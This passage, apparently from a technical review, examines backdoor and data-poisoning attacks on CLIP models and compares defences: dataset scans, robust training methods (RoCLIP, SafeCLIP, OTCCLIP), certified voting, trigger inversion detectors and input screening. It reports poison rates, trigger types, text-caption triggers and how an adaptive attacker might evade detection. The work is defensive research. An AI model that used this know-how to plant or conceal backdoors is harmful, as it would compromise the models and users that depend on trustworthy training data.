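| Colour filter | 99.61% | 0.27% | 97.71% | 12.77% |
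| Slight warping | 99.85% | 0.30% | 96.59% | 22.06% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.74% | 4.36% | 86.16% | 56.07% |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 99.96% | 0.06% | 98.51% | 5.72% |

The scan works very well with ResNet-50 but is much less useful with the vision transformer. An AUC of 96.42% for the checkerboard is only slightly below 99.86%, but it means discarding almost a quarter of the clean data. The simpler $k\text{-dist}$ did better on the transformer for several triggers. To catch 95% of the overlay poison, it discarded 0.07% of the clean images, while SLOF discarded 62.72%. SLOF did better against other attacks, and a trainer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which score to use. DAO made almost no difference on ResNet-50 and was usually a little worse than SLOF on the transformer.

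Huang and colleagues suggest scanning the dataset with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. This seems sensible, as long as the ResNet-50 learns every trigger that the final model would.

The worst result, 71.48% for the clean-label attack on the transformer, is partly due to the backdoor seldom working, which left little to detect. But the warping attack worked even less often on that encoder, and SLOF still scored 96.59%. True captions make the poison harder to find, even when the backdoor is strong. Clean-label poison was also the hardest to detect on the two other datasets, where SLOF scored 89.73% and 89.25% with a ResNet-50 although the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

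The older methods did worse. On the checkerboard with a ResNet-50, ranking pictures by low loss, as in ABL, gave an AUC of 27.86%, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss is too noisy in CLIP because it depends on the other captions in the batch. Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the smallest part of a picture that produces the same output, scored 97.17% but dropped to 48.68% when the captions were true. It also took 11.2 hours, while SLOF took about 15 minutes.

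**Higher poison rates.** SLOF still scored 99.87% when 5% of the images were poisoned, even though a batch then contains about 100 poisoned pictures, which should be harder to detect because they have one another as neighbours. The explanation based on isolated pictures is therefore incomplete. Apparently pictures with the trigger can also be further from one another than ordinary pictures are from their neighbours. SLOF failed only at 10%, where its score fell to 63.00%, and raising $k$ to 256 restored it to 99.99%. An attacker would need to poison 40 million of 400 million images to reach 10%.

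Huang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the scan and controls the training. They added the SLOF score of the poisoned pictures to the training loss to keep the score low, but the scan's AUC rose to 100%. They think the change hid the pictures only among particular neighbours, while the scan draws new ones at random. This is encouraging, but it covers only one way of evading the scan, and someone who only posts images doesn't control the training.

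### Discarding the suspects and retraining

A good ranking is useful only if a model trained on the remaining data is clean. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model from scratch. The attack success rate fell to 0.6% or less for seven of nine attacks, including 0% for the checkerboard, whether the captions were false or true. The exceptions were the colour filter, at 9.6%, and the attack with three triggers and several targets, at 15.0%.

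The change in zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet ranged from −1.0 to +0.5 percentage points. Huang and colleagues conclude that much of what they discarded was worthless. With linear probes, however, ImageNet accuracy fell in all eight cases they report, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. An average over 1,000 classes could also hide larger losses on unusual subjects, which are the most likely to look like outliers.

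Nearly all the pictures the trainer removes are clean. At a poison rate of 0.01%, this copy of Conceptual Captions has about 230 poisoned pictures among its 2.3 million pairs. Removing 1% of the set, which was enough to stop the checkerboard backdoor, discards 23,000 pictures. Even if those include all 230 poisoned ones, 99% are clean. Removing 10% discards 230,000, of which 99.9% are clean. Removing 5% was about enough for the other triggers, which had poison rates of up to 0.1%.

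At best, one in 100 pictures with high scores is poisoned, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole dataset. A high score is therefore poor evidence against any particular picture or the website it came from.

The filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned image. If it misses 5% of the 230, about 12 remain, and Carlini and Terzis found that even 75 produced a weaker backdoor in a dataset of this size. Filtering is less certain to work on larger datasets. If an attacker has 40,000 images among 400 million and the filter catches 95%, the remaining 2,000 are 0.0005% of the set. That is far too few if the attack depends on the share of images that are poisoned, but more than enough if it depends on their number.

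The scan takes 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, or one GPU-hour. Training the first model on the suspect data takes about 100 GPU-hours, and training the second takes about 100 more. The total is roughly 201 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for an unprotected run. On Conceptual 12M, a dataset four to five times as large, each training run took 400 GPU-hours.

A team planning a very large model could reduce the relative cost of scanning by using a smaller model. It shouldn't be too small, because the smallest image model that Carlini and Terzis tested never learned the backdoor, and a model that hasn't learned the trigger can't be expected to separate poisoned images from clean ones. A team that has already trained its model and now suspects the data has already paid for the first training run.

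### The birthday-cake backdoor

Huang and colleagues also scanned Conceptual Captions without adding any poison and looked at the pictures with the highest scores. Many were placeholders with the message "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the pictures they had replaced. Removing these placeholders helps explain why accuracy barely fell.

They also found 798 near-identical pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poison rate at which the checkerboard attack works. Nobody seems to have added them to cause harm, but they closely resemble a poisoned set because hundreds of pictures share one distinctive look and one caption.

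Huang and colleagues tested whether models had learned a backdoor from the cake pictures by using trigger inversion, a search for a pattern that forces a chosen answer. The pattern they recovered from their own model made it match 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures to the cake caption. They repeated the search on a public ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and the pattern they found there worked on 98.92%. The public model had been trained on Conceptual 12M, but they don't report how many cake pictures that dataset contains.

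This kind of search can also find a pattern that fools a model that has no backdoor, so the researchers ran it twice for an ordinary ImageNet class. Those patterns worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The comparison favours the cake pattern, because its search started from a picture of a cake and the other two started from random values. An answer about a cake is also less clearly wrong when the pattern comes from a picture of a cake. The evidence for an accidental backdoor is good but not conclusive. Removing near-duplicates from the dataset would probably have prevented it.

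Accidental backdoors also occur outside captioned data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that act as triggers in models with no planted backdoor. Activation clustering did not help find images with these patterns, and it often rated clean sets as more suspicious than sets that contained them.

### Triggers in the text

Huang and colleagues' scan scores pictures, so it may miss a poisoned caption attached to an ordinary photograph. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, with poison in some of the captions. The attack was meant to make the model return a picture of a boat for any search query containing a trigger word or sentence. A boat came first for 92.66% of queries with the trigger word and 98.68% of those with the trigger sentence, compared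 with 0.38% for a clean model. Between 50 and 75 poisoned pairs were enough to put a boat in the top five results more than 80% of the time. Their method also succeeded at targeted poisoning for 23 of 24 pictures, compared with 15 for an earlier method.

Filtering out garbled text would not help, because the poisoned captions were more predictable to a language model than ordinary web captions. Their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is) was 409, compared with 755 for ordinary captions. Checking whether captions fit their pictures might work better. SafeCLIP, a training method with its own filter, cut the trigger word's success rate from 92.66% to 29.72%, though the trigger sentence still worked 60.96% of the time. Yao and colleagues also tested two other defences, but neither was a scan like SLOF. In principle, a trainer could score caption embeddings in the same way as picture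 embeddings.

The attacker has to write the poisoned captions, so they must be on the web before the maintainer compiles the dataset's list. Hash checks on the images will not reveal them.

A trigger can also be an everyday word. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to search for pictures using an example picture and a written change to it. They replaced the correct answer with the same unrelated picture in all 116 of the 28,225 training examples that contained the word "flower". That picture then came first for 98.63% of queries containing "flower". Users don't have to insert anything unusual, so a search for odd patterns in pictures or text would find nothing.

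Changing only 70 of the 116 examples lowered the success rate to 44.29%. Unchanged examples of a word evidently weaken the attack, and an attacker who controls a few web pages could not alter most of the uses of "flower" in a dataset like LAION-5B. The danger is greater for someone who fine-tunes a model on a small dataset from a stranger. In this version of the attack, every changed example had the same picture as its answer, so counting how often each answer occurs should expose the attack.

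## Training methods that resist poisoned images

A trainer who has filtered a dataset can't know how much poison is left in it. Several teams have therefore changed the training method so that a model can learn from a poisoned dataset without learning the backdoor. Most of these methods exploit the mismatch between a poisoned image and its false caption. Another method trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It provably resists poisoning, but only when few images are poisoned.

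### RoCLIP: swapping the captions

RoCLIP, which Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proposed, depends on how quickly pictures and captions come together. Thousands of captioned cat photographs all push the model in a similar direction, so cat pictures and cat captions get similar embeddings early in training. A cat picture with a checkerboard and a caption about bananas has no such support, and its two embeddings approach each other more slowly. RoCLIP uses the delay to break up the false pair:

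1. The trainer keeps a pool of caption embeddings, about 2% of the size of the dataset, and refreshes it with captions from new batches.
2. On every third pass through the data, the trainer ignores each picture's own caption and uses the nearest one in the pool $\mathcal P$ instead:

$$
t_j^{*}=\arg\min_{p\in\mathcal P}\lVert z^x_j-p\rVert
$$

3. On the other passes, training uses the original captions, because borrowed ones are often inaccurate.
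4. Throughout, the software randomly crops, flips, recolours and blurs the pictures, and swaps, deletes or replaces words in the captions.

In step 2, the cat with the checkerboard will usually get a caption about another cat, or at worst an unrelated one.

Yang and colleagues trained models on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, after adding a 16-by-16 patch to 150 of the images (0.015%). The backdoor succeeded 78% of the time with ordinary training and 0% with RoCLIP. Targeted poisoning worked on 15 of 16 images with ordinary training and on two with RoCLIP. Each pass through the data took about 6% longer with RoCLIP. Yang and colleagues describe its zero-shot accuracy as similar to ordinary CLIP's, but on ImageNet it fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

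Resisting stronger attacks requires more frequent swapping, which lowers accuracy further. To defend against targeted poisoning at rates of up to 1%, the team swapped captions on every second pass. The resulting model's zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary CLIP.

The random alterations (augmentation) in step 4 may provide much of the protection. Yang and colleagues tested them alone on 100,000 pairs, 90 of which carried the backdoor.

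| Training | Backdoor success | Targeted poisoning success | CIFAR-10 linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Caption pool only | 0.67% | 0% | 60.1% |
| Augmentation only | 0.33% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Against the backdoor, augmentation alone worked about as well as the full method and gave a more accurate model. Augmentation takes so little compute that a trainer should probably use it anyway, but this result is not a strong reason to rely on it, because the backdoor was weak to begin with and its patch was always in the top left corner, where a random crop can remove it. Huang and colleagues' checkerboard worked despite the usual augmentation.

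### SafeCLIP: sorting the pairs

The same team then tried to lose less accuracy. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) describes their second method, SafeCLIP, which keeps the original captions but uses only those that seem to fit their images.

The sorting has to happen before the model learns the poison. In a test from the RoCLIP paper, one ordinary pass at a poison rate of 0.01% was already too much. A similarity threshold that removed 95% of the poisoned pairs would also have removed 87.7% of the clean ones. SafeCLIP therefore starts more cautiously:

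1. For five passes, the two encoders train separately. The image encoder learns to give similar pictures similar embeddings, and the text encoder does the same for captions. False captions have no effect at this stage, because it doesn't use the pairing.
2. One pass with the normal CLIP loss follows, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups, such as cat pictures and cat captions, but should be too weak to teach the model a false pair.
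3. The software measures the similarity of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the safe set, and the rest form the risky set.
4. Training continues with the CLIP loss on the safe set and the separate losses from step 1 on the risky set:

$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}(D_{\text{safe}})+\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}(D_{\text{risky}})
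$$

5. After each pass, the software scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

Step 2 is sensitive to the number of slow passes. With one pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set, compared with 12.28% with none and 6.8% with two.

Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on all 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions. A backdoor patch on 0.05% of the images succeeded 100% of the time with ordinary training and 0% with SafeCLIP. Three other backdoors, at a poison rate of 0.15%, had success rates of 58.3% to 100% with ordinary training and at most 0.3% with SafeCLIP. SafeCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, but its average accuracy over ten test sets was about one point higher. The researchers reported that SafeCLIP increased training time by 30%.

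One of those backdoors used true captions, which should make it hard to detect by caption fit. In a separate test on a million pairs, 94.5% of such clean-label poison went into the risky set, but that set held about 89% of all pairs at that stage, so the sorting barely distinguished the poison from ordinary data. The attack still failed completely in a linear probe. Augmentation or the low poison rate may have contributed more to that failure than the sorting did.

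### Two criticisms of SafeCLIP

The first criticism of SafeCLIP is that it wastes clean data. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) write in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that at a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean data in the risky set, which they say harms the model.

SafeCLIP's safe set is small by design, starting at 17.8% of Conceptual Captions even at a poison rate of 0.05%. The set grows with every pass, and the risky pictures still help to train the image encoder. The small loss of accuracy on ImageNet suggests that this works at the lower poison rate. The 2023 paper reports that at 0.5%, SafeCLIP could not separate most of the poison after the first stages, although it also reports 0% success for a patch attack at that rate on MSCOCO.

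*BadCLIP++* calls SafeCLIP's loss of accuracy "impractically high". SafeCLIP stopped nearly every attack in that comparison, but the models' zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only 15% to 21%, compared with 59.7% for the undefended model, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on about 400 million pairs. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CLIP, trained from scratch on 3 million pairs, reached only 19.4%. If the SafeCLIP models also started from scratch on a small dataset, the criticism fails, because most of the gap comes from the amount of data.

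Computing time is a more serious concern. Zhang and colleagues measured 4 hours 11 minutes per pass for SafeCLIP and 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP. They attribute the difference to SafeCLIP's extra augmented copies of the risky pictures, which nearly double the training set. They did not time ordinary CLIP, but if RoCLIP adds 6% to CLIP's training time, SafeCLIP takes about three times as long as CLIP. That is far more than a 30% increase, though the two teams may have used different implementations.

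### Matching regions to words

Zhang and colleagues' own method, OTCCLIP, also replaces captions, but it matches them to images in more detail. RoCLIP compares one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption, which can hide a mismatch in the details. OTCCLIP compares regions of the image with individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the caption.

It does so with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations. Here the sources are regions with weights $k_u$ and the destinations are words with weights $q_v$. Moving weight from region $u$ to word $v$ costs $1-s_{uv}$, where $s_{uv}$ is their similarity. The cost of a match is

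$$
\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}(1-s_{uv})\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\;\; \sum_u T_{uv}=q_v .
$$

Suppose a picture has two regions, a dog and some grass, and its caption has two words, "dog" and "lawn", each region and word having weight one half. If the distance is 0.1 between the dog region and "dog", 0.2 between the grass and "lawn", and larger for the other pairings, the total distance for the best match is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.2=0.15$. If the words were "lorry" and "motorway", the distance for every pairing might be about 0.9, so the total would also be about 0.9.

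On every second pass, OTCCLIP pairs each image with the closest caption from a pool of 10,000, as measured by optimal transport distance. Computing this distance exactly for every candidate would be too slow, so OTCCLIP approximates it with Sinkhorn iteration. Additional loss terms train the model to represent matching image regions and words similarly.

The main test used a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 0.5% poisoned. (The paper gives the rate for targeted poisoning as both 0.05% and 0.5%.) The success rate of a patch backdoor fell from 93.25% to 0%, and the rates for the other three backdoors fell to at most 0.3%. SafeCLIP left the same four at 0% to 5.47%, and RoCLIP left them at 5.31% to 26.27%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a trigger optimised to make the false captions appear to match their images. It never worked, but they tested it only on two much smaller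 datasets.

Choosing captions by transport cost seems to help. When the team went back to comparing whole embeddings, targeted poisoning rose from 0% to 12.5% and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 10.5% to 8.6%.

OTCCLIP's zero-shot accuracy averaged 13.1% over ten test sets, compared with 10.35% for ordinary CLIP. This comparison probably overstates OTCCLIP's advantage. The figures for ordinary CLIP exactly match those in the 2023 RoCLIP paper, where CLIP was trained for 24 passes, while OTCCLIP was trained for 32.

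The table gives each team's own results on Conceptual Captions. Arrows run from ordinary training to the defended model.

| | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1 million | 3 million | 1 million |
| Poison rate, patch backdoor | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Patch backdoor success | 78% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 93.25% → 0% |
| Targeted poisoning success | 93.75% → 12.5% | 93.75% → 0% | 93.75% → 0% |
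| ImageNet, zero-shot | 9.6% → 6.6% | 19.4% → 18.2% | 9.6% → 10.5% |
| Added time | about 6% | about 30% | 53% more per pass than RoCLIP |

SafeCLIP has the best evidence of the three, because its team tested it on the most data and against an ordinary model trained for the same number of passes. None of the three teams tested a universal backdoor with thousands of target classes. Triggers in captions are another gap, since Yao and colleagues report that their poisoned captions got past both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP.

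### A vote among separate models

All of this evidence comes from particular attacks, and a new attack might be more effective. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the model's answer. The best-known one for poisoned training data is Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020).

The trainer uses a hash of each labelled picture to assign it to one of $k$ parts, then trains a separate classifier on each part. To classify a new picture, all $k$ models vote. An added picture goes into just one part, so it can affect only one model and change at most one vote. (Training must be deterministic, so that the other models come out exactly as before.)

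Suppose the winning class has $n_A$ votes and the runner-up has $n_B$. The worst an attacker can do with one added picture is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After $r$ added pictures, the winner still wins if

$$
n_A-r>n_B+r,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad r<\frac{n_A-n_B}{2}.
$$

With 100 parts and a vote of 70 to 30, adding 19 poisoned pictures could at worst make the vote 51 to 49. Adding 20 could produce a tie, which goes to whichever class comes first in the list, according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). The vote therefore withstands 20 added pictures if the original winner comes before the other class in the list, and 19 if it doesn't.

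Replacing a picture counts as one deletion and one addition. The old and new versions may belong to different parts, so one replacement can change two votes, and the same 70 to 30 result withstands only about half as many replacements as additions or deletions. If the dataset is a list of URLs, the trainer could avoid this by hashing each picture's URL instead of the picture itself, since split-view poisoning doesn't change the URL.

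The proof also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the condition that the trigger must not fool models trained without poison. The vote on a picture with a checkerboard is then protected like any other vote.

### Why nobody votes with CLIP

Levine and Feizi could guarantee that adding nine images to CIFAR-10 would not change a model's answer for at least half of the test pictures. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the guarantee held against more than 500 added images. A guarantee against nine images would not cover the attacks by Tran and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 with 250 images, Chen and colleagues, whose glasses attack used 57, or Carlini and Terzis, who used 300 against CLIP.

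Dividing the data into more parts would raise the limit. If the vote still split 70 to 30, withstanding 300 poisoned images would take more than 1,500 models. Dividing CLIP's 400 million pairs among 1,500 models gives each about 267,000. Ordinary CLIP reached 9.6% accuracy on ImageNet with a million pairs, so these models would be very poor. Poor models rarely agree 70 to 30 on one of 1,000 classes. Withstanding 40,000 poisoned images, the higher estimate for an attack on CLIP, would take more than 200,000 models with fewer than 2,000 pairs each.

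Training is less of an obstacle, because each picture goes to only one model and the total computation is about the same as for one large run. Using the models takes much more computation than using a single model, since every one of them must process every new picture. The models also vote on a class name, whereas people who reuse CLIP usually want an embedding. These two problems are probably why nobody seems to have published an attempt at this scale.

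Later research has improved the guarantee, but these problems remain. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each picture to train several of the voting models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture* argues that both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as little data as possible. If that conjecture is right, much better guarantees would require models that can learn from far fewer pictures.

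**Differentially private training** also limits the influence of each picture. The trainer caps how far any one example can move the parameters and adds random noise to each update. In its simplest form, this guarantees that adding one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. For $n$ poisoned examples, the limit is $e^{n\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and 300 poisoned images, that is $e^{300}$, which is too large to guarantee any protection. Reducing it to $e^{3}$, or about 20, would require $\varepsilon=0.01$, and that much noise would probably ruin the model. The noise might weaken a backdoor more than the guarantee implies, but none of the CLIP studies discussed here tested this.

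### Beyond three million pairs

The largest dataset in these tests of CLIP defences had 3 million image-text pairs, less than 1% of the number OpenAI used to train CLIP. Among the smaller datasets, MSCOCO had 80,000 images and Visual Genome had fewer than 11,000.

Yang and colleagues expect SafeCLIP to work on larger datasets, and some of their evidence supports this. The initial safe set grew from 6.25% of the data at 100,000 pairs to 11.4% at a million and 17.8% at 3 million. The poison rate inside it fell from 0.00176% at 100,000 pairs to 0.000375% at a million, but rose to 0.000606% at 3 million.

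The slow pass might not stay harmless on a dataset of 400 million pairs. At the same poison rate, a single pass would include more than 130 times as many examples, both clean and poisoned, as a pass over the small datasets. Two slow passes were already too many on those, so even one might be too many on a large dataset. Nobody seems to have tested this.

RoCLIP may also depend on the model being early in its training. In *BadCLIP++*, a simple patch backdoor still worked 91% of the time with RoCLIP, while accuracy stayed at 57.9%. A model can hardly reach that accuracy from the 500,000 pairs used there, so the defence was presumably applied while fine-tuning OpenAI's already trained CLIP. Such a model already matches clean pictures to their captions, so the delay that RoCLIP exploits may be too short to help.

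SafeCLIP enlarges its safe set by one percentage point per pass, so the number of passes also limits how much data it uses. If the set started at 17.8%, a run of 32 passes, the number in the LAION-400M trial, would add at most 32 points and never use about half of the captions to link pictures with text. A trainer could enlarge the set faster, but Yang and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of letting in poisoned data.

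## Testing and repairing a trained model

Someone who downloads a finished model cannot protect it by filtering the training data or changing the training method. They have the model's parameters and usually a small set of trusted images, but often none of the training data. They can look for signs of a backdoor, check each image before the model processes it, or train the model a little further in the hope that it stops responding to the trigger.

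### Searching for the trigger

Testers can use trigger inversion to look for a backdoor. For each label, they search for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to every picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, the model may have a backdoor. For example, someone would have to repaint a large part of each picture to make an ordinary classifier label them all as bananas, but a small patch is enough if the classifier has a banana backdoor.

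Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern shows there, so the changed picture is

$$
A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta ,
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For each class $c$, the tester solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(f_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),c\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1
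$$

over a set $X$ of trusted pictures. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model answer $c$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it favours small patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The search gives one pattern size $s_c=\lVert m_c\rVert_1$ per class. An outlier test compares each size with the median:

$$
a_c=\frac{|s_c-\operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{med}_j|s_j-\operatorname{med}(s)|}
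$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is suspicious if its pattern is smaller than the median and $a_c$ is above 2. Suppose the patterns for seven classes have sizes 12, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55 and 57. The median is 50 and the median distance from it is 5, so the first class scores $38/7.4\approx5.1$ and the second scores 0.7. The tester would suspect a backdoor aimed at the first class.

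This test depends on most classes being clean. A universal backdoor affects every class, so all the patterns might be about equally small and none would stand out. The tester could instead compare the sizes with those from a clean model of the same design, if one exists.

### Patterns that nobody planted

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that Neural Cleanse often recovers the wrong pattern. In one test on CIFAR-10, it produced a pattern that looked like an aeroplane, which the model classified as "airplane". Even clean classifiers have universal adversarial patterns, which make them misclassify almost any image when added to it. Neural Cleanse can find one of these instead of the real trigger. Size can also mislead, because some triggers, such as a faint reflection, change many pixels slightly.

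Their own method first makes a repaired copy of the model. It then looks for a pattern $T$ that makes the original model $\tilde\theta$ answer $c$ while the copy $\theta^*$ still gives the correct answer $y$:

$$
\min_T\;\ell\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(x\oplus T),c\big)+\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x\oplus T),y\big)
$$

where $\oplus$ adds the pattern to the picture. The two models are nearly identical, so they should share most accidental weaknesses and differ mainly in the backdoor. A pattern that works much better on the original than on the copy is evidence of one. (The printed score subtracts the copy's accuracy, which would give a real backdoor a low score. The second term was probably meant to be the pattern's success rate on the copy.)

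To measure how well backdoored models can be detected, Lukas and Kerschbaum trained sets of clean and backdoored models. The AUC here is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success | Detection, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 | 99% | 80% |
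| CIFAR-10, patch with true labels | 750 | 60% | 81% |
| ImageNet, patch | 100 | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet, patch | 4,000 | 93% | 96% |
| ImageNet, reflection | 500, each repeated 50 times | 74% | 100% |
| ImageNet, Turner and colleagues' distortion | 500, each repeated 50 times | 46% | 55% |

In the patch experiments, the new method beat Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images. It also detected reflections, although it searches for one fixed pattern and a reflection differs from picture to picture. But five poisoned images gave a CIFAR-10 model a backdoor that worked more than two-thirds of the time, and the test barely distinguished that model from a clean one. The ImageNet figures are less precise because they come from only three models per setting. Lukas and Kerschbaum also planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a clean model, and a backdoor learned from the start of training might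 behave differently.

### Encoders without classes

An image encoder has no list of classes to search through. DECREE, a detector from 2023, gets round this by looking for a small pattern that gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings. In outline, it minimises

$$
\lVert m\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{mean}_{u,v}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(e(A(u)),e(A(v))\big)\ge\kappa ,
$$

where $e$ is the encoder, $u$ and $v$ are pictures, $A$ adds the pattern, and $\kappa$ is a similarity close to 1. This exploits the clustering that Carlini and Terzis measured with their backdoor z-score. The tester doesn't need to guess the target class, only to notice that an unusually small pattern is enough.

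DECREE examines the image encoder, so it can miss a trigger in the text. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AMDET, a detector for text encoders. They noticed that when a caption contains a trigger, a backdoored encoder gives all the caption's tokens similar representations, with an average similarity of about 0.8. The encoder's attention, which normally focuses on the start-of-text marker, shifts to the trigger.

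To find a trigger, AMDET searches for a list of numbers that it can insert, as if it were a word, at the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts. Searching word by word would take too long, since a trigger can be a whole sentence. The list must make the tokens resemble one another, move the output away from what the prompt alone would give, and have a different effect on an older version of the model that the tester trusts.

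The same search found such a list in OpenAI's official CLIP. When it was inserted, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder drew nearly the same picture whatever the rest of the prompt described. Wang and colleagues regard this as a natural weakness, like the universal adversarial patterns in image models. AMDET tries to exclude such cases by changing the numbers slightly and checking how the loss changes. The loss forms a smooth basin around a planted trigger but is irregular around a natural one.

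Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders. On average it found 88.9% of the backdoored ones, taking about five and a half minutes per model on one graphics processor. It still worked when the attacker trained the backdoor to avoid the similarity between tokens. All the backdoors came from an attacker who controlled the training, so the results are weak evidence of how well AMDET would detect backdoors planted through poisoned web captions.

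### What a negative test shows

For one of the two kinds of attack on CLIP, AMDET would flag 275 of 300 backdoored models and 40 of 300 clean ones, by its published rates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models on a download site have a text backdoor. At those rates, AMDET would flag about 9 of the 10 and 132 of the 990 clean models. Only 6% or 7% of the flagged models would have a backdoor, so a positive result is a reason for further tests. About one of the 859 or so models that passed would have a backdoor.

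The calculation covers only the kinds of trigger in the experiment. Passing AMDET does not rule out a checkerboard trigger in the picture, nor does passing DECREE rule out a trigger word. Trigger inversion can also miss the kinds of trigger it is designed to find, because the search gets stuck, the trigger changes from picture to picture, or too little poison left only a weak trace. In the CIFAR-10 test with five poisoned images, the trace was weak but the backdoor was still usable.

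Lukas and Kerschbaum cite theoretical work from 2022 showing that an attacker who controls the training can plant a provably undetectable backdoor. Someone who only poisons web images doesn't control the training, so a negative test is better evidence about a model from a trusted laboratory than about one from a stranger. In both cases, a negative test lowers the probability of a backdoor, and how much depends on how well the test has worked on similar models.

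### Screening pictures in use

A user can also check each input picture for a trigger without examining or changing the model. This is the only option for someone who uses the model through a paid interface and can't see its parameters. An older method, STRIP, overlays other images on each picture and measures how much the model's answers change. If they barely change, the picture may contain a trigger, because a trigger tends to force the same answer whatever else the picture shows.

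Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, try to find the trigger and paint over it. Their program, CLIPGuard, works in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves.
2. It uses a public segmentation model to outline the objects and patches within the most influential cells.
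3. It repaints each of these regions with plausible background and scores the region by how far the embedding moves and how much the picture's similarity to its best-matching texts drops.
4. It keeps the repainted version of any region that scores above a threshold, and CLIP then classifies the result.

CLIPGuard uses only the embeddings and needs no trusted data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned CLIP on datasets with 10% poison and tested seven attacks. On STL-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, average success fell from 98.4% to 3.2% across four older attacks and from 96.6% to 3.5% across three newer ones. One of the newer attacks writes a misleading word in the picture. CLIPGuard reduced its success from 95.3% to 5.0%, even though the attack needs no backdoor and a repair aimed at backdoors would not be expected to stop it.

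The screen also damages clean images, because the most influential part of a clean image is probably its subject. With the older attacks, clean accuracy on STL-10 fell from 90.0% to 84.0% on average.

Some of the results are hard to interpret. The undefended models scored about 58% on the set labelled ImageNet, which is Imagenette and has just ten easily distinguished classes. OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP scores 59.6% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the poisoned fine-tuning may have harmed these encoders. CLIPGuard also did well against faint overlays. If those covered the whole picture, as overlays usually do, it is unclear why repainting one region would remove them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test CLIPGuard against an attacker who knew about the screen and might, for example, spread the trigger over several regions.

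With the recommended grid of 8 by 8 cells, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per picture on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on Imagenette. Screening a million pictures at the slower speed would take one high-end graphics card 11 days. That speed may be acceptable for a door lock or a medical scanner, but hardly for a service that sorts every photograph its users upload.

### Repair with a small clean dataset

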